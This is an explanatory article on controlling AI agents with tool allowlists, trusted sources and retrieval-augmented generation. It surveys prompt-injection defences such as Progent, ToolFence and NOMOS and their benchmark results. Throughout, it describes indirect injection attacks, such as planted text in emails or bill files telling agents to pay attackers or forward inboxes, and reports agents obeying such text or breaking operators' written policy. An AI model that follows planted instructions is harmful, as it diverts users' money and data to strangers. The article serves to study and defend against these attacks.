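# Tool allowlists, trusted sources and retrieval-augmented generation as controls on AI agents

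## What tool allowlists and trusted sources are meant to do

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a task in several steps by calling tools and reading their results. A tool is software that the model can request by name, for example to search a folder, send an email or run commands on a computer. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, contrasts agents with plain language models, which take one input, give one output and keep nothing from one exchange to the next. An agent keeps a record across many turns, plans ahead and changes things outside itself. Its mistakes can therefore do more harm than a chatbot's bad answer, such as losing someone's file or paying an invoice twice.

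Operators, the companies and people who deploy agents, commonly limit this risk in two ways. They give the agent only tools from an approved list, called an allowlist. They also have it answer from documents they have approved, usually through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which fetches passages from a collection and puts them in the model's prompt, the text the model reads before it writes. Both restrictions rely on a list that someone has approved, but they act at different points and differ greatly in how strongly they restrict the agent.

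A company might give its staff an assistant that can only search the staff handbook and send email. This small example shows almost everything that can go right or wrong with tool allowlists and trusted sources.

### The agent loop and the policy check

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes an agent's working cycle in the documentation for its Agent SDK, a kit for building agents. The model receives the user's request, the operator's standing instructions, a description of each tool and the conversation so far. It then produces text, a tool call or both. A tool call is a request to run a named function with stated arguments. The handbook assistant, for example, might call "send email" with a recipient, a subject and a body. Software outside the model runs the function and returns the result to the model as text. The cycle repeats until the model produces a response without a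 tool call. In Anthropic's example, a user asks the agent to fix some failing tests. The agent runs the tests and gets three failures, reads two files, edits one of them, runs the tests again and reports that all three pass.

In this cycle, the model only emits requests, and a separate program executes them. A policy, meaning a set of machine-checked rules about what to allow, can therefore be applied between the request and its execution. When the handbook assistant's model emits a request to send an email, the checking program compares the request with the rules. If the rules permit it, the message goes to the mail server. If not, the email is not sent, and the model receives a rejection message instead of a result. According to Anthropic, the model then typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. Operators can also check what a tool returns, and Anthropic's kit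 lets them replace that output before it reaches the model.

Anthropic's version of this check runs in a fixed order: the operator's own code, rules that deny, rules that require confirmation, a general permission mode, rules that allow, and finally a call back to the operator's program for anything still undecided. A deny rule overrides an allow rule. The "allowed_tools" setting approves the listed tools in advance but leaves unlisted tools available, so it is not an allowlist in the usual sense. What happens to the unlisted tools depends on the permission mode. In the most permissive mode, an agent whose list contains only "Read" can still write files and run commands. An operator who wants unlisted tools refused has to pair the list with the "dontAsk" mode, which denies any call that would otherwise require confirmation. Even then, calls that never needed approval, such as reading files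 in the working directory, go through whether or not the operator listed them.

### Allowlists, blocklists and three principles from 1975

An allowlist permits only what it names, while a blocklist permits everything except what it names. *Guide to Application Whitelisting* (Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2015), written for the US standards agency NIST, explains the difference for programs on an office computer, using the older words "whitelist" and "blacklist". Antivirus software works from a blocklist of known threats, so a new threat gets past it. An allowlist can block a new threat without recognising it, because the threat isn't on the list. The guide tells organisations to expect to need dedicated staff to maintain the list, and to try it in a monitoring mode first, since every software update can break it. It also describes a "graylist" for items that nobody has judged yet, where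 the software may ask the user to decide. Anthropic's confirmation rules do much the same for tool calls.

The classic argument for refusing by default dates from 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder's tutorial *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out eight design principles for systems that many people share. Three of them matter most for agents.

The principle they named "fail-safe defaults" is to base decisions on permission rather than exclusion. They argued that this makes mistakes easier to notice. Suppose the company forgets to put a room-booking tool on the assistant's allowlist. An employee asks for a room, the request fails, and somebody complains the same day. If the company instead uses a blocklist and forgets to block a tool that exports the payroll, ordinary use is unaffected, so nobody learns of the gap until someone exploits it.

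"Complete mediation" means checking every access to every object for authority. Saltzer and Schroeder warn about reusing the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. Operators commonly pick an agent's tools once, at the start, and nothing checks the individual calls afterwards, which violates this principle. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) examines whether common agent frameworks check each call by default. As its title suggests, having a tool does not settle whether a given use of it is allowed. A stricter policy can also inspect the arguments of a call, such as the recipient of an email.

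Complete mediation is hard to achieve. Anthropic's documentation gives the example of a rule that forbids edits under a certain folder. The rule blocks the agent's file-editing tools and the usual shell commands that write to files, but it does not block a script that the agent runs and that opens the files itself. Blocking the script's access requires enforcement by the operating system.

"Least privilege" is the principle that every program and user should have only the permissions that the job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder's first reason for it is that it limits the damage from an accident or error, which can happen without an attacker. The handbook assistant needs permission to read the handbook but not to edit it. It may need to email the human resources department, but it probably doesn't need to be able to email any address.

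They wrote that the principles "serve best as warnings" rather than laws, and that a violation is a reason to review the design. Treating them as warnings suits agents, because operators often cannot know in advance which permissions a task will need. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, discusses granting permissions only when a task calls for them and revoking them straight afterwards. But it notes that much of the appeal of agents lies in recurring jobs, such as updating a calendar from the inbox every day, and that users will soon tire of granting the same permission every morning.

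### How retrieval-augmented generation works

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez et al., 2020) introduced RAG under that name. A language model stores what it learned in training in its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, where facts are hard to inspect or update. Lewis and colleagues gave the model a second memory made of plain text, which people can read and edit.

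Lewis and colleagues split a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each. One neural network turned each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, and a second network did the same for each question. Both networks had been trained to give similar vectors to a question and a passage that answers it. The system scores each passage by taking the inner product of its vector and the question's vector (multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results). It keeps the k passages with the highest scores, where k was 5 or 10 in training. The system then joins these passages to the question, and a language model writes the answer.

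Many products add citations, a step that Lewis and colleagues' system didn't have. Each passage in the prompt has a label, and the operator instructs the model to attach a label to each claim. The model writes these citations itself, so they can point to passages that don't support the claims.

In symbols, with x for the question, y for the answer and z for a passage, the main version of their method is:

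p(y|x) ≈ Σ p(z|x) · p(y|x,z), summed over the top k passages z

The factor p(z|x) is the weight that the retriever gives to a passage for this question, and it grows exponentially with the inner product of the two vectors. The factor p(y|x,z) is the probability that the model writes the answer y given the question and that passage. The probability of the answer is approximately the sum of the products of these two factors over the top k passages. It is approximate because the sum leaves out the millions of passages below the top k.

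Some invented numbers show the formula at work. An employee asks how many days of leave she has. The retriever finds two pages, the current leave policy with weight 0.7 and a superseded one with weight 0.3. After reading the current page the model would write the correct figure with probability 0.9, and after reading the old page with probability 0.1. The correct answer then has probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. The old page has dragged it down from 0.9, and nobody attacked anything. (Many present systems skip the sum and put all k passages into one prompt, which leaves the model to weigh them against each other. The old page is still in there.)

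Swapping the documents changes the system's answers without retraining the model. Lewis and colleagues listed 82 political offices whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018, and asked their system who held each one. With the 2016 Wikipedia it named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly, and with the 2018 Wikipedia it named 68% of the 2018 leaders correctly. When the years didn't match, the scores fell to 12% and 4%. For a company, most of the appeal is being able to update an assistant's answers by editing the handbook.

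### Blocking an action and influencing an answer

The same paper also contains evidence that the model is not limited to the retrieved text. On Natural Questions, a test built from real search queries, the system answered correctly in 11.8% of the cases where no retrieved passage contained the answer. Some of those answers may have come from clues in the passages, and others from the model's own parameters. The parameters did contribute in another experiment, in which the system wrote quiz clues about Ernest Hemingway. Once it had produced the first word of a book title, the weights on the passages evened out, and the model could finish the title without the passages.

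Lewis and colleagues reasonably count the 11.8% as a strength, because a system that can only copy retrieved text would have scored zero. But it is a problem for an operator who wants answers only from the handbook, because the model can write things that no approved document contains, and some of them may be false.

With a tool check, by contrast, no wording in any prompt can get an email sent if the email tool is off the list and the check covers every route to the mail server. The Frontier Model Forum calls controls of this kind, such as limits on tools and network connections, deterministic because they give the same result whatever the model has read. Probabilistic controls, such as classifiers that flag suspicious text, reduce the rate of failure. The Forum advises keeping some firm limits outside the agent's reasoning, where manipulated text cannot override them.

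With RAG, an operator can guarantee where the retrieved text comes from, because a search tool that can open only the handbook cannot return a page from the open web. Nobody can guarantee in the same way what the model will write after reading that text. How it uses the passages is a matter of probability, and so is whether it follows an instruction like "answer only from the handbook".

### Four questions inside the word "trusted"

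A trusted source is, strictly, one that the operator has approved. People tend to assume the word also means that the source is what it claims to be, that only authorized people can edit it, that it is accurate, and that it is relevant to the question. None of these properties implies the others, and the handbook can fail each of them separately.

The assistant might be reading the wrong file, such as a draft saved under the handbook's name. Sedgewick and colleagues warn against approving software by filename alone, since someone can replace the file and keep the name. The same problem applies to documents. They prefer a digital signature combined with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents. A hash changes with every edit, including legitimate ones, so it suits a program better than a handbook that human resources revises every month.

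Even if the file is genuine, every employee may be able to edit its page of tips for new starters, or an outside insurer may maintain its page on benefits. The same guide describes approval by folder as very weak on its own, because it admits whatever anyone places in the folder, and as stronger when only authorised administrators can add or change files. Lewis and colleagues listed "human-writable" memory as a merit of their system, which it is if the operator knows who can write to it.

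Even if the company locks the handbook so that only human resources can edit it, the handbook can still be wrong. The leave page might still give 25 days because nobody updated it when the company moved to 28 in January. Signatures and permissions don't catch this error, because they only establish which department published the page. Lewis and colleagues concede that Wikipedia, or any other external source, will probably never be entirely factual. An answer can therefore be grounded, meaning that the retrieved text supports it, and still be false. Remedies include giving every page an owner and a review date.

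A retriever can return an irrelevant page even when nothing is wrong with the page itself. Suppose a contractor asks about parental leave, and the retriever returns the page on parental leave for employees. The page is authentic, locked and correct, but it gives her the wrong answer. Similar vectors indicate a similar topic and similar phrasing, but they don't show that a passage answers the question. Lewis and colleagues measured something close to this on FEVER, a test in which a system judges claims against Wikipedia. In 71% of cases, the top-ranked passage came from an article that the test's annotators had marked as evidence, and in 90%, at least one of the top ten passages did. These figures slightly overstate the retriever's accuracy, since a 100-word passage from the right article may not contain the evidence. When the evidence is insufficient, the model should decline to answer,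 which researchers call abstention, but nothing in the retrieval step makes it do so.

### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Who can write to a source also matters because of prompt injection, in which a model follows text in the material it reads as if it were an instruction from its user. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes direct injection, in which a user types the hostile text, from indirect injection, in which the text is in a web page, document or tool result that the system later retrieves. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, gives the example of a recruitment system that reads a CV with a hidden line telling it to approve the candidate. The system may follow the line as a command instead of treating it as part of the document.

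A model is open to prompt injection because it receives the operator's instructions, the user's request and the retrieved passages as one stream of text. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) compares the problem with SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs a visitor's input as a command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by keeping commands and data strictly apart. But a language model only ever has a "next token", the next fragment of text to predict, as an NCSC official put it in ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*, so prompt injection may never be totally mitigated in the same way. Developers train models to prioritise instructions over data, and they mark which text is data. The NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* describes these methods as attempts to impose this distinction on a technology that lacks it,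 and proposes thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy" instead.

The phrase "confused deputy" comes from Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates source code into something a machine can run. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write files in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics, and the company kept its billing records in the same directory. One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system allowed it, and the billing information was lost.

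Hardy had trouble finding anyone to blame, because the code that wrote the output was correct when its programmer wrote it and became wrong only when somebody else added the licence. He concluded that the compiler held authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the company that installed it, and had no way to specify which it was using. This made it a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its own authority on someone else's behalf. Tymshare first patched the system so that a program could switch between its two authorities, but soon found applications that needed more than two. Hardy came to favour capabilities, which are unforgeable tickets that both identify a file and grant the right to use it. A user would give the compiler a ticket for the output file, but could not direct it to the billing records because he would have no ticket for them.

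The handbook assistant is a deputy in this sense. The company gives it a mail account, and anyone who can edit a handbook page can change what it reads. If a page contains an instruction to forward an employee's correspondence to an outside address, and the model follows it, the message goes out under the company's authority at a stranger's request. This can happen even though both tools are on the allowlist and the handbook is a trusted source. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey, describes the agent as using privileges on the user's behalf, so manipulation that once produced incorrect text now produces incorrect actions. Permissions that are broader or last longer than the task needs make the problem worse.

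*The Stochastic Deputy* (2026) argues that no defence based on the model's reasoning can be guaranteed to work, even with a better model, because instructions and attacks arrive through the same channel and a defence that catches most attacks still misses some. The paper instead adapts Hardy's solution to a system that several customers share. A tool call in such a system would normally state whose records to fetch. The paper removes that field from the tool, so the model has no way to name another customer. The handbook assistant's general email tool could likewise be replaced with one that writes only to human resources and has no recipient field. An injected instruction might still make the assistant send a foolish email to human resources, but it could not make the assistant email anyone else.

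Limiting an agent's authority does not prevent all harm, because permitted steps can be harmful in combination. Chu makes this point about agents in general, and the forwarded correspondence is an example, since both reading and sending were allowed. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) therefore criticises relying on either of two defences alone. It argues that filtering hostile text without limiting the agent's authority treats the symptom, and that limiting authority without tracking what untrusted text has influenced addresses only part of the cause.

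The Frontier Model Forum's version of the email attack works only because the agent can read text from strangers, access private messages and send mail out, so removing any one of these abilities stops it. The company could let only human resources edit the handbook, keep private correspondence out of the assistant's reach, or restrict where its email goes. Each restriction makes the assistant less useful to somebody. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, the NCSC advises that a language model may be the wrong tool, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*.

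## Listing tools against listing tool calls: the AgentDojo filter and Progent

An operator can limit an agent to what its task needs by listing the tools it may use, such as "send email", or, more narrowly, the particular calls it may make, such as "send email to human resources". Researchers have tried both kinds of list on AgentDojo, a benchmark, or fixed set of tests, that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024. The results show how many attacks each kind stops and how much ordinary work it prevents.

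### AgentDojo and its tool filter

In AgentDojo, an agent works in four simulated settings: a bank, the workplace chat service Slack, a travel booking service, and an office with email, calendars and files. The benchmark has 97 user tasks and 629 attack tests, according to *DRIFT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Each attack test combines a user task with an attacker's goal. For example, a user asks the agent to pay a bill, but the file with the bill also contains planted text that tells the agent to send money to a stranger. When the agent has finished, the benchmark's software checks in the simulated accounts whether the stranger got the money.

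The attack success rate is the share of attack tests in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. Utility is the share of ordinary tasks the agent completes, which AgentDojo measures both with and without an attack. An attack success rate means little without the utility, because an agent that refuses every tool call would have an attack success rate of zero but be useless.

AgentDojo comes with a few simple defences, including a tool filter. Before the agent starts, a language model reads the user's request and lists the tools the task requires, and the software removes the rest. The model makes this choice before reading any outside data, so planted text cannot influence the list. If the user wants a summary of this week's calendar, the agent gets no payment tool, so instructions planted in an email cannot make it send a payment.

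When the task needs the payment tool, an agent that has it can pay any account, including the attacker's. Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, call this a within-tool attack, because the agent uses an approved tool with an argument that the attacker chose. A cross-tool attack makes the agent use a tool unrelated to the task. In their tests, the filter stopped many cross-tool attacks but did noticeably worse against within-tool ones. Only 85 of the 609 AgentDojo pairs they used were within-tool attacks, so an average over the whole benchmark understates this weakness.

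The filter can also remove a tool that the agent later needs, because it fixes the list before the agent has read everything that determines which tools a task requires. With Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, the filter cut attack success on AgentDojo from 15.5% to 2.1%, but the share of tasks completed without an attack fell from 59.8% to 42.3%, a loss of more than a quarter. A longer list would recover some of those tasks, but the filter would not restrict how the agent used the added tools.

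### Progent's rules

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) replaces the list of tools with rules about calls. Each rule allows or forbids calls to one named tool when the call's arguments meet certain conditions. For example, a condition can require an amount to be below a limit, a recipient to be on a list or an address to fit a pattern. An operator could allow payments of up to £200 to the electricity company and no other payments.

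When the agent requests a tool call, Progent checks the arguments against the rules for that tool, starting with the forbid rules, and applies the first rule whose conditions they meet. An allow rule therefore cannot override a forbid rule. If no rule fits, Progent blocks the call, following the refusal by default that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended. After a block, Progent can end the run, ask the user or return an error message. Shi and colleagues normally use the error message, which gives the reason for the block and reminds the agent of the user's original task.

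No language model takes part in this check, but Progent has one write a new policy for each task, because no single policy suits every request. The agent needs the email tool when the user says "email Alice an update", but when the user wants a summary of unread emails, that tool mainly gives an attacker a way to get data out. Like the tool filter, the model sees only the user's request and the tool descriptions when it writes the policy. Operators can add fixed rules, which Progent checks first and the task's policy cannot override.

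### How a policy may change during a task

A policy written before the agent has read anything soon goes out of date, so Progent lets a model revise it. After each tool call, a model first decides whether the policy might need to change. It is given the call but not the result, which keeps planted text out of that decision. If so, a model reads the result and proposes a new policy. Planted text can influence this second step, and Progent guards against this by comparing the proposed policy with the current one.

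Write A(P) for the set of all tool calls that a policy P permits. A proposed policy P' is a narrowing of P if

A(P') ⊆ A(P)

which means that P already permits every call that P' permits. Progent applies narrowings automatically. Any other change is an expansion and needs approval, even if it removes ten permissions and adds only one.

These sets can be infinite, since an email can have any text in its body, so the software cannot compare them call by call. It uses an SMT solver, a program that works out whether any values could satisfy a set of logical conditions. Let Φ_P(v) be the condition under which P permits a call to some tool with arguments v: no forbid rule for the tool fits v, and at least one allow rule does. For each tool, the solver tests whether

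Φ_P'(v) ⇒ Φ_P(v) for all v

A proposed policy is an expansion if it permits any call that the current policy does not. Suppose the current policy allows payments of up to £100 to Alice or Bob. A proposal to allow only payments of up to £50 to Alice is a narrowing. A proposal to allow payments of up to £50 to Alice or Carol is an expansion despite the lower limit, because it permits a payment of £10 to Carol, which the current policy does not.

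Between approvals, then, the set of permitted calls can only shrink or stay the same:

A(P⁽⁰⁾) ⊇ A(P⁽¹⁾) ⊇ A(P⁽²⁾) ⊇ …

Shi and colleagues call this property monotonic confinement. It holds even if planted text completely fools the model that writes the updates. It does not guarantee that the first policy was sensible or that whoever approved an expansion was right to do so.

### The to-do list example, policy by policy

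Shi and colleagues explain Progent with an example in which a user asks the agent to carry out the instructions in an email titled "TODOs for the week". The first policy, P1, permits only a search for emails with the specified sender and subject. A tool filter would already have trouble here, because nobody can tell from the request which tools the to-do list will require.

The email asks for a summary of the user's recent emails to be posted to the user's own Slack account. The model proposes P2, which adds permission to read emails, look up Slack account details and send Slack messages. P1 permitted none of these, so the solver classifies P2 as an expansion, and P2 takes effect only after approval.

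The agent looks up the account and finds the user's Slack name. The model then proposes P3, which allows Slack messages only to that name. P2 already permitted those messages, so P3 narrows the policy and Progent applies it without asking anyone.

Next the agent reads the 20 most recent emails, one of which contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to an outside address. If the model that maintains the policy ignores the instruction, P4 is the same as P3. If the model follows it and proposes adding the email-sending tool, the solver detects that this would expand the policy, and the approver can keep P4 the same as P3 by refusing. In this example, the agent follows the instruction and tries to send the inbox. P4 has no rule that allows sending email, so Progent blocks the call and returns an error. The policy stays the same for the last step (P5 = P4), and the agent posts its summary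 to the user's Slack account as the user wanted.

This works only if the approver approves P2 and rejects the email tool. In both cases, text in an email led the agent to request more permissions, and the solver classes both requests as expansions. The difference is that the user asked the agent to follow the first email and never mentioned the second. The solver reduces how often approval is needed, but the approver still has to notice this difference because the solver can't detect it.

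### What happened to the attacks

In the main experiments, OpenAI's GPT-4o was both the agent and the model that wrote the policies. Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. On AgentDojo, attack success fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. With the tool filter, more attacks succeeded and the agent completed fewer tasks. Three programs that try to detect planted text had many false alarms and many misses.

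Shi and colleagues ran a second test on Agent Security Bench (ASB), which has ten agent scenarios and five attack templates. Attack success fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still worked used tools that seemed relevant to the task and had names and descriptions closely resembling those of legitimate tools. The researchers doubt that a person could tell these tools from legitimate ones without knowing beforehand which to trust. Handwritten rules reduced attack success to 0%.

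The AgentDojo result is impressive, but the 1.0% measures how well GPT-4o writes policies, including when it has just read planted text. It seems to do this well. The result isn't evidence for monotonic confinement, because every expansion was approved automatically, so the solver's verdict changed nothing. Shi and colleagues also tried three attacks on the policy updates themselves, again with automatic approval, and these raised attack success only slightly.

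They then varied who approves the changes. With the initial policy and no updates, 2.5% of attacks succeeded, so most of the protection was in place before the agent read anything. Accepting changes that narrowed the policy and rejecting all that expanded it gave the lowest attack success rate of the fully automatic settings. Approving every change let slightly more attacks succeed, but gave better security and utility than the fixed initial policy. With human review, no attacks succeeded.

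That last result depends on Shi and colleagues' assumption that the reviewer would never allow payments to unrestricted recipients and would reject any expansion that added a malicious address. The paper acknowledges that real users will sometimes approve the wrong thing, and people who get many such requests tend to stop reading them. Progent's requests were at least rare in the AgentDojo experiments, where only 6% of policy updates were expansions.

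### What happened to the ordinary work

An earlier version of the Progent paper reported that automatically written policies lowered utility on AgentDojo from 79.4% to 76.3%. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) quote these figures in *NOMOS*, but found a larger drop when they ran Progent's public code on the banking tasks, with the open model Gemma 4 26B as both agent and policy writer. Utility fell from 79.2% to 62.5% without an attack and from 64.9% to 52.1% under attack. Attack success fell from 46.5% to 5.6%.

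Yu and colleagues were comparing Progent with their own competing system, and they used a different model. They had only 16 banking tasks, so the size of the loss is very uncertain (their 95% interval runs from about 4 to 31 points). But their account of the failures is convincing because it goes case by case. Of the 16 attacks that got past Progent, nine came from a single task, in which the user asks the agent to pay a bill "like last month". Three came from a task to pay the bill in a named file, and four from refunds to someone in the transaction history.

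The user does not state the account number in any of these tasks. A model that writes the rules from the request alone therefore cannot fill in the recipient, and if it leaves the recipient open, the attacker's account passes the check. Progent then allows any use of the payment tool, as the tool filter would. In other tasks, the model wrote a policy too narrow for the agent to finish the job.

### Harm that Progent does not address

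On AgentDojo, Shi and colleagues always allowed non-sensitive, read-only tools because agents commonly need them to plan. The agent can therefore read material its task doesn't require and may then put it in a permitted message. Progent can restrict the recipient, but in the to-do list example the body of the Slack message could contain any text. CaMeL and FIDES, two other research systems, instead track where data came from and where it may go.

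An attacker may also achieve their goal through a call that the policy permits. Two of AgentDojo's travel attacks try to make the agent pick a legitimate hotel other than the one it should have chosen. Shi and colleagues removed these attacks from all their experiments. They argue that someone who controls the hotel information could falsify it without any prompt injection, and that a person would be fooled as well. That is a fair reason to treat this as a different problem, but it still affects the traveller, and the 1.0% figure excludes it.

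Sometimes there is no harmful call to block. In DRIFT, Li and colleagues give the example of planted text that tells the agent to recommend a certain hotel in its final answer, so the agent gives bad advice after calling all the right tools. Li and colleagues also object that Progent leaves planted text in the agent's memory, where the agent and the model that updates the policy may read it again. DRIFT uses a language model to find instructions that conflict with the user's request and remove them before they reach the memory. This covers attacks that Progent cannot, but only as reliably as the model recognises the planted instructions.

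Progent can only check calls that pass through it. Developers can build it into an agent with a few lines of code. Users who can't change the agent's code can run it as a separate program between the agent and its outside tools, but calls to the agent's built-in tools then bypass it.

### Checking where an argument came from

ToolFence goes further than Progent in controlling arguments. Before the task starts, a language model is given only the user's request and trusted tool descriptions, and it drafts a set of permissions. For each argument that matters to security, a permission records where the value must come from. Some values must match the user's request exactly, while others must appear in the output of a particular tool during the current session. Each permission also limits how many times the agent can use it.

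A user might ask the agent to pay $100 to whoever is named in a certain bill file. The permission fixes the amount at $100 and requires the recipient to be in the output from that file. If the agent tries to pay a different account because of a message from somewhere else, the payment fails the check, even though the tool and the amount are correct. This deals with the kind of task that defeated Progent in the banking tests, as long as the attacker cannot edit the bill. If he can, he can put his own account number in the approved file and the payment will pass, so the operator still has to consider who can write to a trusted source.

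When the agent needs a step that the draft left out, a separate language model reviews the request and can grant it. With Qwen3-Max, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, Li and colleagues obtained these results on AgentDojo:

| Defence | Utility without attack | Utility under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.3% | 55.2% | 21.2% |
| Tool filter | 48.3% | 46.2% | 1.5% |
| CaMeL | 43.1% | 45.2% | 0.0% |
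| ToolFence | 64.3% | 62.1% | 0.0% |

ToolFence stopped every attack and lowered ordinary utility by two points, while the tool filter lowered it by 18 points and still let some attacks through. Under attack, the agent with ToolFence completed more tasks than the undefended one, presumably because planted instructions no longer diverted it.

Li and colleagues also removed parts of ToolFence one at a time and tested the results on ASB with Llama 3.3 70B. Without the checks on arguments, attack success rose from 5.1% to 24.0%, while utility under attack hardly changed (44.3% to 45.0%). Without the reviewing model, which allows the permissions to grow, attack success stayed about the same, at 4.8%, but utility under attack fell to 35.8%, below the 40.1% of an agent with no defence.

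In a further experiment, Li and colleagues looked at individual calls that agents had proposed in AgentDojo's banking tasks. A permission that named only the tool let through 89% of the unauthorized calls. A permission that also fixed the source of the arguments, the stage of the task and the number of uses let through 6%. Part of this drop was built into the test set, because they had added repeated calls and calls made at the wrong stage. The calls that still got through all came from one task, in which the user's request gives the attacker's account as that of a new landlord. No check on where the account details came from can catch these calls, because the details did come from the user.

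ToolFence did much worse on AgentLAB, a benchmark of long attacks that spread planted text over many records. With Qwen3-Max, it reduced attack success from 76.3% to 29.4%. By the time the harmful step comes up, it can look necessary for the task, and the reviewing model may grant too broad a permission.

### Newer models on a real machine

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the models in the ToolFence tests were not the strongest of 2026 either, so these results don't show whether better models would still need such checks. *LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) tested five newer models in OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers. The agent had a real machine with working test accounts for email and chat, and a cryptocurrency wallet with a small balance. The 169 attacks included attempts to make the agent forward private emails, turn off the firewall or transfer money.

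Without added defences, attacks succeeded 10.7% of the time with Claude Opus 4.6, 16.6% with Kimi K2.5, 27.2% with GPT-5.3-Codex, 27.8% with GLM-5 and 29.6% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The choice of model matters, but all 15 attacks that arrived through group chats worked on all five models. Zhao and colleagues traced this to OpenClaw, which passed messages from anyone in the group to the model under the same label as messages from the user. A better model may not help much when the software around it mislabels messages this way.

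They then added two defences and repeated the attacks with GPT-5.3-Codex, and no attack succeeded. One defence scans incoming text for suspicious phrases, and the other applies fixed rules to each tool call and its arguments to allow the call, block it or hold it for a person to review. The agent made 899 tool calls on 123 ordinary tasks, and the rules held eight for review and blocked one.

These are very good results, but Zhao and colleagues are careful not to claim much for them. They wrote seven of the rules to protect what their attacks targeted, such as the wallet. Those rules left out many of the tools in the ordinary tasks, which helps explain why so few calls were interrupted. Calls held for review also count as stopped attacks in the 0% figure, which is right only if the reviewer rejects them. And the share of interrupted calls is not the same as utility, because a single blocked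 call can ruin a task.

### Turning a written policy into checks

Companies often already have written rules, for example that staff may pay only known suppliers. NOMOS, a system by Yu and colleagues, turns a document of such rules into checks on tool calls. A language model reads the document once and proposes rules, using a fixed list of conditions that programmers have prepared. Ordinary software then looks for defects in the proposed rules. The checks don't use a language model while the agent works.

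The search for defects was essential. The policy for a shop's customer service agent said to authenticate the customer before doing anything else. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two tools that do the authenticating, so no conversation could have got past the first step. In a trial without any defect checks, 8 of 14 rules for an airline and 3 of 5 for the shop could not work.

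Other mistakes show up only in use. A telecoms policy said to check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request, but the model wrote a rule that blocked the request if the bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues found the mistake by replaying old conversations. The rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in conversations where the agent had done its job properly.

On AgentDojo's banking tasks, NOMOS allowed payments only to people whom the user had named or who appeared in the transaction history. None of the 288 attacks succeeded. Utility without an attack fell from 79.2% to 70.8%, while utility under attack rose slightly, from 64.9% to 67.4%. AgentDojo has no written policies, so Yu and colleagues wrote them, and they revised the banking policy after seeing that it interfered with ordinary tasks.

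The rule's wording leaves a gap. In 8 of the 288 tests, the agent responded to planted text by sending money to somebody already in the transaction history. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, this happened in 11 of 140 tests, for a total of $41,250 in simulated money. The user had not asked for any of these payments, but the policy permitted them all and AgentDojo did not count them as successful attacks.

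Tightening a rule can make an agent much less useful. In the Slack tasks, one correction to the rules reduced the attacks that got a harmful call through from 15 in 105 to none, but cut utility without an attack from 57.1% to 14.3%. Much of the legitimate work in those tasks requires the agent to act on names and addresses that it finds by reading. Planted text also makes the agent act on what it reads, so a rule that accepts only recipients named by the user blocks that legitimate work along with the attacks.

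NOMOS also reduced mistakes that didn't involve an attacker. In τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer service conversations, an undefended airline agent broke the company's written policy in 66.3% of the calls that changed a record, most often by acting without the customer's confirmation. NOMOS reduced this to 2.6%. The agent also made 116 changes instead of 353, because the checks refused many of its attempts, but it completed 47.6% of the tasks, compared with 39.2% without NOMOS. That difference could be chance when the agent had one attempt per task, but the improvement was statistically significant when Yu and colleagues required it to succeed two, three or four times in a row. For the shop agent, violations fell from 30.8% to 6.9% and task success stayed about the same.

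## Errors without an attacker: GitHub Copilot's shorter tool list and tools that return wrong results

An agent can misuse an approved tool without being attacked. It may pick the wrong tool, fill in the arguments badly or act on a false result. A shorter tool list makes it easier to pick the right tool, but doesn't affect whether the tool's results are correct.

### Why a long tool list causes mistakes

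The model normally reads a description of every tool it has before it starts on a request. The total length of these descriptions grows quickly when an operator connects outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets agents find and call tools offered by separate programs, called MCP servers. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) gives an example of five servers, including GitHub and Slack, with 58 tools in total. The tool descriptions take up about 55,000 tokens, more than a quarter of the 200,000 the model can take in at once.

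Long lists also contain tools that look alike. Anthropic reports that the most common failures are choosing the wrong tool and passing the wrong arguments, especially when tools have similar names, such as "notification-send-user" and "notification-send-channel". An agent that confuses these two could send a private message to a whole channel.

An agent can choose the right tool and still pass it the wrong arguments. A tool for filing support tickets may have a due date field but not specify whether to write "2024-11-06" or "Nov 6, 2024", so the model has to guess even if its tool list is short. Anthropic lets developers attach sample calls to a tool's description, and in its internal tests these raised accuracy on complicated arguments from 72% to 90%.

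### GitHub's cut from 40 tools to 13

In late 2025, GitHub shortened the default tool list of its programming assistant, Copilot. In the code editor VS Code, Copilot's chat agent had about 40 built-in tools, and MCP servers could bring the total into the hundreds. GitHub's post *How we're making GitHub Copilot smarter with fewer tools* describes an agent that ignored explicit instructions, misused tools and called ones it didn't need.

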